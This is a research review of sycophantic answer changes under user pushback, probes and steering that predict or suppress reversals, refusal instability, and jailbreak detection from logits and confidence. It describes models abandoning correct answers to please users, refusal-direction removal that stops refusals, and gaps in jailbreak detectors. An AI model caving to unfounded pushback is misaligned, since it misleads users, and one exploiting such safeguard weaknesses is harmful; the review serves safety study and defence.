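A user's objection rarely comes with a known error rate, so it is hard to say how much weight a model should give it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) solved this by replacing the user with an imaginary second language model whose accuracy they stated in the prompt. They mostly tested Google's Gemma 3 12B, which had to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They computed its confidence from its logits, which they rescaled so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible.

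Suppose the model has confidence $c$ in its answer and an adviser with accuracy $a$ chooses the other option. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become

$$c' = \frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a) + (1-c)a}$$

This is below one half exactly when $c < a$. A rational model should therefore change its answer only if the adviser's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which Bayes' rule favors switching | Confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time |
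|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Low confidence predicted switching, but the model gave up answers that it should have kept. Advice that is right half the time on a two-option question provides no information, yet after receiving such advice the model changed most answers that it held with less than 77% confidence. Some of those answers would have changed without the advice, because Kumaran and colleagues hid the model's first answer from it in this part of the experiment, so it chose again from scratch at temperature 1.

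Changes in confidence show a similar result. Opposing advice changed the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule implies it should, while agreeing advice changed it only 1.1 times as much.

Switching drops more gradually around these confidence levels than Kumaran and colleagues' description, "cliff-like", suggests. By the slopes they report, confidence must rise by 24 to 37 points for the switching rate to fall from 90% to 10% of its maximum. The slopes also imply that, with the 70%-accurate adviser, the model would still change roughly a third of its answers at full confidence. A deferral rule with a single confidence cutoff would therefore misclassify many flips.

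The model was less likely to change its first answer when it could see it. Opposing advice changed 85% of answers when the first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. Visible answers never changed when the advice was neutral or in agreement. Seeing its first answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 points. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a related effect in six newer models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user.

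The same confidence score can come with very different chances of a flip, depending on what the model sees next. Most of Yao and colleagues' models gave up their first answers when the user named an alternative, even though they could still see those answers, as in an ordinary chat, which should have made them less likely to switch.

### A fault or a reasonable update?

A rational model would also change its mind mostly when it was unsure. By the formula above, a 70%-accurate adviser who disagrees should lower the model's confidence from 55% to 34%, enough to change its answer, but from 95% only to 89%. The increase in switching that Guo and colleagues measured on split questions is therefore not by itself evidence of a fault. They compare it to what social psychologists call informational influence, in which people follow others who they think may know better. Yielding despite certainty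 is closer to normative influence, in which people go along to avoid conflict.

The strongest support for the charitable reading comes from logic puzzles that differ in how hard they are to check. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, with reasoning switched off, against a simulated user who insisted on the same wrong answer three times. They judged whether a model could solve a puzzle by its first answers in other conversations about that puzzle. On the harder type of question, models ended up adopting the user's answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve and 35.5% about puzzles they couldn't.

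Most of these concessions don't count as caving, because the model had no correct answer to abandon. When Yang and colleagues switched two of the models to maximum reasoning, both solved nearly all of the hard puzzles, and the rate at which they adopted the user's answer fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. A model that seems to be trying to please the user may therefore be unable to check the user's answer.

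In the same study, the ability to check an answer doesn't fully explain when models give in. When a user pushed a personal choice, which has no correct answer, the models endorsed it in 77% of conversations.

Whether a model rechecks its answer after the objection also matters. Huang and Zhang tested this with the arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15% of replies when nobody objected, and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with new calculations ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly skipped the calculation. When it skipped the calculation under pressure, it changed its answer 98% of the time, and a user's opinion made it abandon correct answers more often than wrong ones. A flip rate alone would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's capitulations.

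Training a model to hold firm can therefore make it less likely to correct its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers when a user pushed back without evidence. On a fact-checking benchmark, the share of correct answers it gave up fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after reading a relevant reference note fell by 53.7 points. They found similar trade-offs in most tests on two other models, and even training models both to hold firm and to correct mistakes didn't reliably avoid them.

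Models seem to give in too readily when unsure, though some deference seems reasonable. A model that doesn't know an answer has good reason to take a confident user seriously, but not to follow an adviser whose stated accuracy is no better than a coin toss, or to switch just as readily when it favors its own answer by a wide margin.

Whether the habit helps or hurts also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If a model gives up a share $k$ of its correct answers and fixes a share $c$ of its wrong ones, pushback raises accuracy whenever the initial accuracy is below

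$$\frac{c}{c+k}$$

This is Lee's break-even rule. For Qwen3-4B with room for a full reply, $c$ was 43.2% and $k$ was 13.6%, so the break-even accuracy is 76%. The model gained 5.7 points, which implies that its initial accuracy was about 66%. If it had started at 90% and responded to the challenge in the same way, its accuracy would have fallen by about 8 points.

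## Do hidden states reveal a coming reversal that confidence misses?

Confidence is a single number, so two answers with the same confidence can come from very different hidden states. If part of that difference reflects how the model will respond to an objection, a probe could predict reversals that confidence misses. To show this, a study has to compare the probe with confidence on the same cases, and few do.

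### How to build a reversal probe

Lee did make the comparison, in these steps:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model. Just before it answers, store the hidden state at every layer and the probability of the letter it chooses.
2. Add the user's challenge, let the model reply freely, and read its final letter from the logits.
3. Keep the questions that the model first answered correctly. Label each one by whether the final answer was still correct (held) or wrong (caved).
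4. Train the probe on some of the questions and score the others, rotating until every question has a score from a probe that never saw it.
5. Compute the AUROC of confidence alone, then of confidence combined with the probe's score.

The combination in the last step is called stacking. A second small classifier takes both numbers as inputs, in the simplest form as

$$P(\text{cave}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 c + \beta_2 s)$$

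where $c$ is the confidence and $s$ the probe's score. If the probe only repeats what confidence already shows, adding $s$ won't improve the ranking of new questions.

The probe needs to be compared with confidence because confidence is computed from the same stored hidden states. A probe that detected only low confidence could still have a respectable AUROC.

### Reply length changes the labels

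Lee tested three Qwen3 models and OLMo-2 7B on questions from MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Lee used the same challenge every time but varied the limit on reply length.

| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, MMLU | 96 | 3.9% | 3.3% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
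| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

Longer replies raised the correction rate by 6 to 31 points but changed the caving rate much less. A short limit can force a model to give its final answer halfway through a calculation. Even with 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-4B reached the limit in 6% of its replies. It abandoned 38.7% of its correct answers in those replies, compared with 12.4% in the replies it finished. Hard questions take longer to work through, so difficulty probably explains some of that gap.

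OLMo-2 never changed an answer when it had to respond to the challenge immediately. When it could write a full reply, it opened 80% of its replies with a concession such as "You're right" but abandoned only a fifth of its correct answers. An opening concession is thus a poor sign that the answer will change.

The limit affects the probe because the hidden state before the first answer is the same under every limit, but its label can be "held" under one and "caved" under another.

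### A modest gain over confidence

Adding the probe to confidence improved the forecast in three of four runs on MMLU.

| Model | Reply limit (tokens) | AUROC, confidence alone | AUROC, with probe | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.057 (0.026 to 0.091) |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 0.797 | 0.841 | 0.044 (0.018 to 0.072) |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 0.754 | 0.806 | 0.052 (0.027 to 0.076) |
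| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 0.777 | about 0.764 | −0.013 (−0.045 to 0.018) |

In the three successful runs, ranking answers by confidence put 20% to 25% of the pairs of caved and held answers in the wrong order. Adding the probe removed about a fifth of those mistakes. The probe helped, but most of the predictive information was already in the confidence.

The probe alone never significantly beat confidence. This may be because the probe has to learn from a limited number of examples what confidence provides directly. The probability of the chosen letter depends on which letter is leading, and a single weighted sum can't easily express that.

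The fourth run had only 295 correct answers, 58 of which the model abandoned, while each hidden state had 4,096 entries. With so many weights and so few examples, a probe easily fits chance patterns in its training data. Lee suggests that the run was too small. The interval rules out a gain as large as those in the other runs for this probe, but a probe with more training data might do better.

Some reversals happened at high confidence. Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had given at least 90% probability, and OLMo-2 abandoned 12.8%. Qwen3-4B's overall rate was only slightly higher, at 13.6%, so most of its correct answers, and most of the ones it abandoned, probably had at least 90% probability. Flagging only answers below 90% would therefore miss most of the reversals, even though confidence ranks the answers fairly well.

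### Beliefs that depend on other beliefs

A different kind of probe also suggests that hidden states contain information beyond the strength of an answer. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) starts from the idea that a model can support two claims equally strongly even though one is easier to dislodge. In its example, a model assigns similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also rates "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, which makes the Norway claim more fragile.

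They train a probe to estimate from hidden states whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They then run the model on sentences of the form "Given x, P", where $P$ is a claim it treats as true and $x$ is any other statement it doesn't treat as false. The stability of $P$ is the share of these statements that leave its probability above a threshold $t$:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\#\{x : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}}{\#\{x\}}$$

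A claim's probability alone typically explained less than half of the variation in this score. Dies and colleagues then repeatedly challenged 12 models on claims from three subjects. Among claims with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more on average in 30 of the 36 model-subject combinations.

This is encouraging because the score measures how a claim responds to disturbances, which the margin doesn't. But the "30 of 36" figure reflects only the direction of each difference, and the 36 tests share the same claims. The probability Dies and colleagues matched on is the probe's estimate, so the result doesn't show an advantage over the model's confidence in its own answer.

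### One tendency to change, or two?

A model could cave because it tends to change its answer whenever a user objects, whether the answer is right or wrong. To test this, Lee trained a probe only on questions that the model first answered incorrectly, to distinguish the answers the model later corrected from those it kept. Lee then used the probe to score the questions that the model had answered correctly. If one tendency drives both kinds of change, the probe should also give high scores to the correct answers that the model will abandon.

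| Model | Reply limit (tokens) | AUROC for caving, by layer | Gain over confidence, by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 0.59 to 0.67 | 0.032 to 0.066 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 0.41 to 0.49 | −0.010 to 0.016 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 0.58 to 0.69 | 0.036 to 0.081 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 0.44 to 0.60 | −0.033 to 0.016 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 0.57 to 0.68 | 0.009 to 0.032 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 0.53 to 0.58 | −0.013 to −0.004 |

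When replies were kept short, the probe trained on corrections also predicted caving, and it usually improved on predictions made from confidence alone. When longer replies were allowed, it added nothing to confidence. The hidden states were taken at the end of the user's challenge, before the model replied, so they were the same under both length limits and only the final answers differed.

The most likely explanation is that a model without room to reason changes its answer mostly because of a general tendency to change. With enough room, the outcome depends more on the reasoning in its reply, which affects right and wrong answers differently. Even with short replies, though, the shared signal was weaker than confidence alone.

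### A signal at layer 3

The most striking probe result also has the fewest controls. It comes from *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025), which mainly studies what happens when a user repeats the same short message nine times. When the message was "Think again", Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1%. Repeating the question instead changed accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points.

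They described the drift with two probabilities, the chance $k$ that a correct answer becomes wrong at the next turn and the chance $c$ that a wrong answer becomes correct. If both stay constant, accuracy settles at $c/(c+k)$, which is also Lee's break-even accuracy. This two-probability model tracked average accuracy fairly well, but it can't show which answers will change because it gives every correct answer the same risk of becoming wrong.

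He and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma 3 4B to predict whether the answer would change at the next turn. With the prompt "Think again", the probe's score rose from 0.50 at layer 0 to 0.89 at layer 3 and stayed there through the remaining layers. With "You are wrong", it peaked at 0.58 at layer 5 and then stayed between 0.51 and 0.55. The paper describes these scores as predicted probabilities in one place and as accuracy in another, but 0.5 is chance in both cases because half of the examples were changes. "Are you sure?" produced too few changes to train a probe.

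The 0.89 is hard to interpret. He and colleagues trained on 80% of the labeled turns and tested on the rest, but they don't say whether they kept all the turns of a question on the same side of the split. A conversation with nine follow-ups yields several nearly identical cases, so the probe may have scored well partly by recognizing questions on which Gemma kept switching. They also didn't compare the probe with confidence as a predictor or compute error bars.

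The early layer is another reason for caution. A few layers are probably too few to rework a math problem, but they are enough to detect how often the user has said "Think again" or which letters the model has already given. If Gemma tends to alternate between two letters, or to settle on one after several turns, the conversation text is enough to predict the next change. Training a classifier on only the turn number and the earlier answers would show how much of the 0.89 these patterns explain.

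Leakage between the training and test turns can't easily explain all of the results, since it should have helped the "You are wrong" probe as well. The difference between the two probes may mean that changes after "Think again" follow a pattern within each conversation, and that a flat contradiction disrupts this pattern.

### Holding out whole questions

A signal that looks strong can disappear when a classifier is tested on questions it wasn't trained on. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged two models on trivia questions. In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, their classifier had an AUROC of 0.814 on its training data. This fell to 0.53 when they held out every conversation about a question before scoring it. In the larger sample, the best AUROCs on held-out questions were 0.582 for one model and 0.548 for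 the other.

Larger models gave better results in a follow-up. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) tested eight models with four kinds of pushback, such as plain doubt and an appeal to expertise. They selected questions on which a model caved under one kind of pushback but not another. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state before the model stuck to its answer from the average before it caved, then averaged these differences into a single direction. On held-out questions, a hidden state's position along this direction distinguished caving from not caving with an AUROC of 0.778 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.720 in Qwen2.5-14B and 0.710 in Llama-3.1-8B. The five smaller models scored between 0.57 and 0.68.

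First-answer confidence is the same in every conversation about a given question, so it can't have produced this direction. The direction must reflect something about the particular objection, which makes it closer to a measure of the push than of the margin.

Part of the signal comes from the wording of the objections. Each question appeared only once with each kind of pushback, so a conversation in which the model gave in and one in which it held its answer to the same question always contained different objections. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the components in the first layer separated the two groups better than their own chance threshold, although that layer is too early to encode a decision to give in. Directions computed separately for each kind of pushback pointed roughly the same way, so wording is probably not the whole explanation. The hidden states were also read after the objection,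 so even a clean signal would detect a reversal rather than forecast it.

### Watching the reasoning unfold

When a model reasons at length, the reversal may not exist yet at either of these points. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentences where four reasoning models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, committed to a user's wrong suggestion. Each conversation first gave the user a personal stake, then had the user ask a science question and suggest a wrong answer. Duszenko kept only questions that the model usually answered correctly without this pressure.

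To find the decisive sentences, Duszenko cut the reasoning before and after each sentence, had the model finish it 20 times from each cut, and compared the shares of correct answers:

$$\text{importance} = (\text{share correct without the sentence}) - (\text{share correct with it})$$

A sentence that lowers the share by at least 50 points is a sycophantic anchor. In one conversation, a user whose grandmother had lost her village to a tsunami wrongly suggested tidal waves as part of the answer to a question about tectonic plates. The model favored the correct answer until its fifth sentence, which cited the tsunami as a reason to choose the user's option. The log ratio of the two answers' probabilities fell from 5.4 to −2.4.

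Probes had a balanced accuracy of 74% to 85% (chance is 50%) at telling these anchors apart from sentences that committed the model to the correct answer. In a separate test at different token positions, accuracy was 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt and 73% to 78% at the end of the anchor. Duszenko concludes that the signal builds up during the reasoning. That fits the Llama model well, whose probe rose from 55% to 73%. But in the other three models, more than half of the probe's final advantage over chance was already present at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning.

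At this stage, a probe can be compared with predictions based on the text the model has already written. A classifier that only counted words matched the probe in one Qwen model, at 74%, and beat it in the Falcon model, 76% to 67%. In the Llama model the probe was clearly better, 92% to 77%. These figures include weaker anchors. For the strongest anchors, the probes also did better by 3 to 5 points in the two Qwen models.

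Duszenko does not compare the predictions from hidden states with the log ratio, which was measured at every sentence and directly shows which answer is ahead. Groups of anchors also came from the same response. Duszenko describes keeping the class balance equal across the test folds, but not keeping anchors from the same response in one fold, so some of the accuracy could come from recognizing a conversation.

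### Different objections use different parts of the model

A reading taken before an objection also has to predict a process that hasn't started. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, traced that process through attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. They ran each question first without a user's opinion, then with a wrong one. They then copied the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second. If this moved the model back toward its original answer, that head had helped change the answer.

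In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion reached the last position of the prompt around layer 12, but the answer there didn't settle until about layer 17. A small set of early heads carried the opinion, and switching them off removed most of the agreement with the user while hardly affecting accuracy on questions without an opinion. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, and when the opinion came as a reply to the model's first answer.

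For "Are you sure?", only four of the top ten heads were the same, and several of the others strongly encoded the model's original correct answer. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. A probe trained on one kind of objection may therefore fail on another, which fits the earlier finding that models differ in which kind of objection affects them most.

### Does the signal cause the reversal?

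A probe can predict caving without detecting its cause, so researchers also change the hidden state and check whether the behavior changes with it.

Lee did this by steering, or adding a fixed vector to the hidden state while the model runs. The vector was the average state after the challenge when the model kept a correct answer, minus the average when it caved. In Qwen3-4B, adding eight times this vector at layer 18 reduced caving from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the correction of wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy didn't change. Random vectors of the same length had no consistent effect, so the direction does influence whether the model changes its answer, but adding it suppresses good changes as well as bad ones.

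Removing the part of the vector that caving and correction shared didn't help, and neither did Lee's attempts to apply the vector only to answers that seemed correct. In Qwen3-8B, the vector reduced caving from 4.8% to 3.2% at best, while random vectors moved caving and correction together. In OLMo-2, its effect couldn't be distinguished from a random vector's.

These tests provide little evidence about the forecast. The steering vector came from hidden states after the challenge, whereas the probe that improved on confidence used states from before the first answer. Lee also steered the Qwen models without letting them reason before the final answer. That setup is close to the short-reply condition, where caving and correction shared a signal.

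Aamir and Bin Adil instead removed their direction from the hidden state at every layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share of correct answers that the model abandoned fell from 17.8% to 13.0%. The same edit had no detectable effect in Llama-3.1-8B or in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the direction had been a poorer predictor. They conclude that a better probe is more likely to have found a cause, which is plausible but based on only three models. Lee's result raises the concern that the edit also suppressed corrections, but they measured its effect only on questions that the model had first answered correctly.

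*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for a more selective edit. Its probes identified caving with up to 99.6% accuracy, but they were trained to tell sycophantic outputs from non-sycophantic ones, so they may have been detecting reversals already in the text. Using these probes to steer the full hidden state barely changed Gemma-3-4B's caving rate, which went from 40.7% to 41.2%. Steering a few attention heads lowered the rate to 34.4% in Gemma-3-4B and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B.

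Genadi and colleagues don't report how often the models corrected wrong answers, but their accuracy figures are enough to calculate it. With steering, the correction rate rose from about 24% to 39% in Gemma and fell from about 25% to 22% in Llama. Neither change resembles the collapse that Lee found. The percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions, so steering reduced Gemma's abandoned answers only from 35 to 31. Llama's fell much more, from 44 to 21, although random vectors in the same heads also lowered its caving rate, to 42.7%.

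## Do undecided refusals predict when a harmful request will succeed?

Indecision could predict when a refusal will fail if jailbreaks mostly overturn refusals where the model was already close to complying. Many refusals are unstable, but a jailbreak can also move a model directly from confident refusal to confident compliance, and a measure of indecision would miss those cases.

### How often refusals change

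In Larsen's test of 876 plainly worded harmful requests, the flip rate depended partly on which model judged the replies. Llama 3.1 8B changed its decision at least once in 20 attempts on 32% of the requests when Llama 3.1 70B was the judge, and on 27.3% when Claude 3.5 Haiku was. For the two models that both judges graded, the flip rate averaged 26.8% with Claude as the judge and 17.5% when Larsen kept only the replies on which the judges agreed.

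Some flips were small, because a change from a refusal to a hedged, partial answer counted as a flip. The flip rate averaged 24.9% across all four models. It fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. In 89% of these 112 requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed, compared with 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. That is about 100 very unstable copyright requests, while the whole set had only about 125 by the Llama judge's verdicts. The category counts don't add up exactly, but the imbalance is large. Much of the strongest indecision was therefore about whether copying a text is harmful.

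Larsen also estimated how many attempts an attacker would need. The model complied at least once in 13% of request-model combinations, and the median for those was two attempts. This low median makes refusals look weaker than they are. It means that in half of these combinations the model complied at least half the time, so it was already inclined to answer many of these requests.

Eight features of a request's text, such as its length and number of alarming words, predicted which requests were unstable (AUROC 0.73). This prediction uses nothing from inside the model, so an internal signal should beat it on the same requests before anyone concludes that the signal detects indecision.

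Rewording also changes refusals. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied harmless requests that look risky, using about 10,000 prompts made up of 2,000 originals and their paraphrases. For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it accepted. They computed a "confusion" score from differences in the token vectors, the token probabilities and how predictable each text was. Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B each refused about 4.7% of the prompts, but 41% of Mistral's refusals scored above the cutoff for confusion, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

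The hundredfold gap in rates exaggerates the contrast, because it comes from applying a fixed cutoff to scores whose averages differ only modestly (0.737 against 0.670). The score also rises as the two wordings become more different, so a model that contradicts itself on two almost identical prompts can score lower than one that contradicts itself on two loosely related ones. The score requires one accepted and one refused prompt, so it can only be computed after the model has contradicted itself.

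### Refusals that form during reasoning

A chat model that doesn't reason first has to start refusing or complying in its first few tokens. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its reply, and whether it will refuse or comply can change at any point in that chain.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, measured how much of the variation in a model's refusals comes from its chain of thought. They gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four open-weight models, sampled five chains of thought per prompt and five replies per chain, and scored each reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). For each prompt, they compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores with the average standard deviation within a single chain. If a model always refuses after one chain and always complies after another, the overall standard deviation is 0.5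 and the within-chain average is zero.

Fixing the chain reduced the variation in all four models. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation within a chain averaged only 0.003. Some reduction would appear even if the chain made no difference, because small groups vary less. For example, a single compliant reply among 25 gives an overall standard deviation of 0.20 but an average of 0.08 within chains. However, chance can't explain why every model had some prompts on which its 25 replies were sharply divided overall but almost perfectly consistent within each chain.

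Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 such prompts for each of two models and regenerated the rest of the text after every sentence of the chain. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one request about identity theft, 15 continuations of one opening sentence averaged a compliance score of 0.98. Another opening, which differed mainly in mentioning that someone had asked the question, led to a score of 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

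For prompts like these, a reading at the end of the prompt can at best show that the model might either comply or refuse, but not which opening sentence it will sample.

### Reading refusal from inside the model

Researchers often look for refusal in the hidden states, using a *refusal direction*. They average the hidden states from prompts that the model refuses, subtract the average from prompts that it answers, and scale the result to length 1:

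$$r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{answered}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{refused}} - \bar h_{\text{answered}} \rVert}$$

The dot product $r \cdot h$ then measures how far a new hidden state lies toward refusal. Earlier research found that removing this component from the hidden states of ordinary chat models reliably stops them from refusing. In Yamaguchi and colleagues' reasoning models, removing it also increased compliance, but less reliably, and it typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%. A single direction therefore seems to capture less of what determines refusal in these models.

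Studies compute the "refusal direction" in different ways. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Park, Park et al., 2026) subtracts the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, whether or not the model refused them. The resulting direction can therefore mix recognizing harm with refusing. This matters because *HARC* (2026) finds that the directions for harmfulness and refusal diverge in Llama-3.1-8B, most in the late layers.

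Park and colleagues' main signal needs only the logits. They made one list of words typical of compliance, such as "Sure" and "Step 1", and one typical of refusal, such as "Sorry" and "harmful". At each step $t$ they averaged the ten highest logits from each list and took the difference:

$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t)$$

$S_0$ is the value at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

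$S_0$ can rank attempts, but its raw value doesn't show whether a refusal is undecided, because zero doesn't mark a near-tie between complying and refusing. $S_0$ averaged above zero in all 12 combinations of model and attack, including three in which the attack failed more than 90% of the time. In one of those three, Mistral's average was 4.5 although only 5% of the attempts succeeded. In a check on 60 attempts against Llama, changing the word lists moved the average $S_0$ from 1.55 to values between −2.61 and 4.00, while its AUROC stayed between 0.96 and 0.97.

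### What the contest between refusing and complying predicts

Park and colleagues made 720 jailbreak attempts, using 60 harmful requests, three kinds of attack and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A separate safety model judged that 285 of the attempts succeeded.

Over the whole reply, the compliance words stayed ahead in 92.3% of the successful attempts, but also in 49.7% of the failed ones. Compliance was ahead in about 479 replies, of which 263 (55%) were successes, compared with only about 22 (9%) of the remaining 241. A lead for refusal is therefore fairly good evidence that an attempt failed, but a lead for compliance is little better than a coin toss for identifying a success. Because the measurement covers the reply itself, it detects successes only after the fact.

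| Signal | When it is available | AUROC for success |
|---|---|---|
| $S_0$ | before the reply | 0.680 |
| Average of $S_t$ over the first five tokens | early in the reply | 0.771 |
| First step at which refusal leads | during the reply | 0.784 |
| Average of $S_t$ over the whole reply | after the reply | 0.758 |
| Refusal keywords in the text | after the reply | 0.748 |

Only $S_0$ is a forecast, and it is the weakest signal in the table. The best detector only slightly outperformed searching the reply for refusal keywords, though it can raise an alarm sooner.

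The forecast also worked much better on some models than on others. Averaged over the three attacks, the AUROC of $S_0$ was 0.85 for Llama, 0.74 for Gemma, 0.65 for Mistral and 0.56 for Qwen. These averages are probably slightly too high, because Park and colleagues seem to have chosen the direction of the score separately for each combination of model and attack, so none could fall below 0.5. Llama's average also includes two attacks that succeeded only five and three times. A probe trained on the hidden state at the first step reached an AUROC of 0.72 on Qwen, so that state held information that the fixed word lists missed.

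Plain token entropy predicted success almost as well as the logit contest in one check on 60 attempts against Llama, with an AUROC of 0.898 compared with 0.932, but few of those attempts succeeded. Under one attack on Qwen, both measures were similar for the successful attempts and for all attempts.

Park and colleagues also tested a rule that stops a reply if refusal hasn't become the leading option within five tokens. It cut the attacks' success rate from 39.6% to 13.1% and stopped no replies to plainly worded harmless requests. But it stopped replies to 46% of harmless requests written in the same format as the attacks, so the signal responds partly to the format. Most users of closed models couldn't apply the rule, because these services typically reveal at most the 20 most likely tokens, and those included only 2% to 3% of the refusal words.

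### When the first token misleads

If a reply were a single token, the formula for disagreement between repeated samples would directly give the chance of a flip. But a refusal is longer, and judging it by its first token can mislead in two ways.

Ordinary margin and entropy measure indecision about the next token, which isn't necessarily indecision about refusing. Suppose a model gives "Sure" a probability of 35%, "Here" 33%, "Certainly" 31% and "Sorry" 1%. The logit margin between the top two tokens is only 0.06 and the entropy is 1.14 nats, but the model will almost certainly start to comply. If the first token is instead "I" with 99% probability, the entropy is close to zero, but the reply could still be "I can't help with that" or "I can explain".

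Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, checked how often the first word of a reply fails to distinguish refusals from successful jailbreaks. They paired requests that a model refused with jailbreak versions of the same requests that succeeded. The two replies began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 pairs for Llama-3.1-8B (10%) and 82 of 1,504 for Gemma-2-2B (5.5%). Some successful jailbreaks produced an explicit refusal before the harmful answer. These failures were concentrated in a few kinds of jailbreak, so the first word is a poor shortcut for those kinds, though a reasonable one on average.

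### Confidence as a jailbreak detector

Several detectors use the model's uncertainty to spot jailbreak prompts. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) started from the observation that Llama gave the first token of its response a lower probability after a jailbreak prompt than after a harmless one. The table shows how well low first-token confidence identified two sets of jailbreak prompts in six older models.

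| Model | AUROC, automatically generated jailbreaks | AUROC, handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.887 | 0.924 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.890 | 0.828 |
| Guanaco 7B | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.771 | 0.627 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.171 | 0.431 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.047 | 0.551 |

Indecision identifies jailbreak prompts well on Llama 2, but it fails completely on Vicuna for the automatically generated prompts, where the signal is reversed. An AUROC of 0.047 means that Vicuna 13B was more confident after the jailbreak prompt than after the harmless one in about 95% of pairs, so an alarm that flags near-ties would have missed almost all of these jailbreak prompts.

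Chen and colleagues improved the detector by adding a short, friendly instruction before every prompt and raising the temperature when computing confidence. This increased Vicuna's scores on the automatically generated prompts to 0.796 and 0.937.

Changing the temperature can help because it can change which of two prompts counts as more confident. With three options and a temperature of 1, logits of 10, 9 and 1 give the top option a probability of 73%, and logits of 10, 8 and 8 give it 79%. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 62% and 58%, so the first prompt now counts as more confident. Adjusting the temperature may be good engineering, but the reversal shows that whether a prompt counts as "low confidence" depends partly on the temperature.

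These scores measure how well detectors recognize jailbreak attempts, including failed ones, so they don't show which attempts will succeed. The harmless prompts also came from different collections than the jailbreaks, so a detector could do well partly by recognizing the source. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), for example, one probe separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.933, but it also separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.792.

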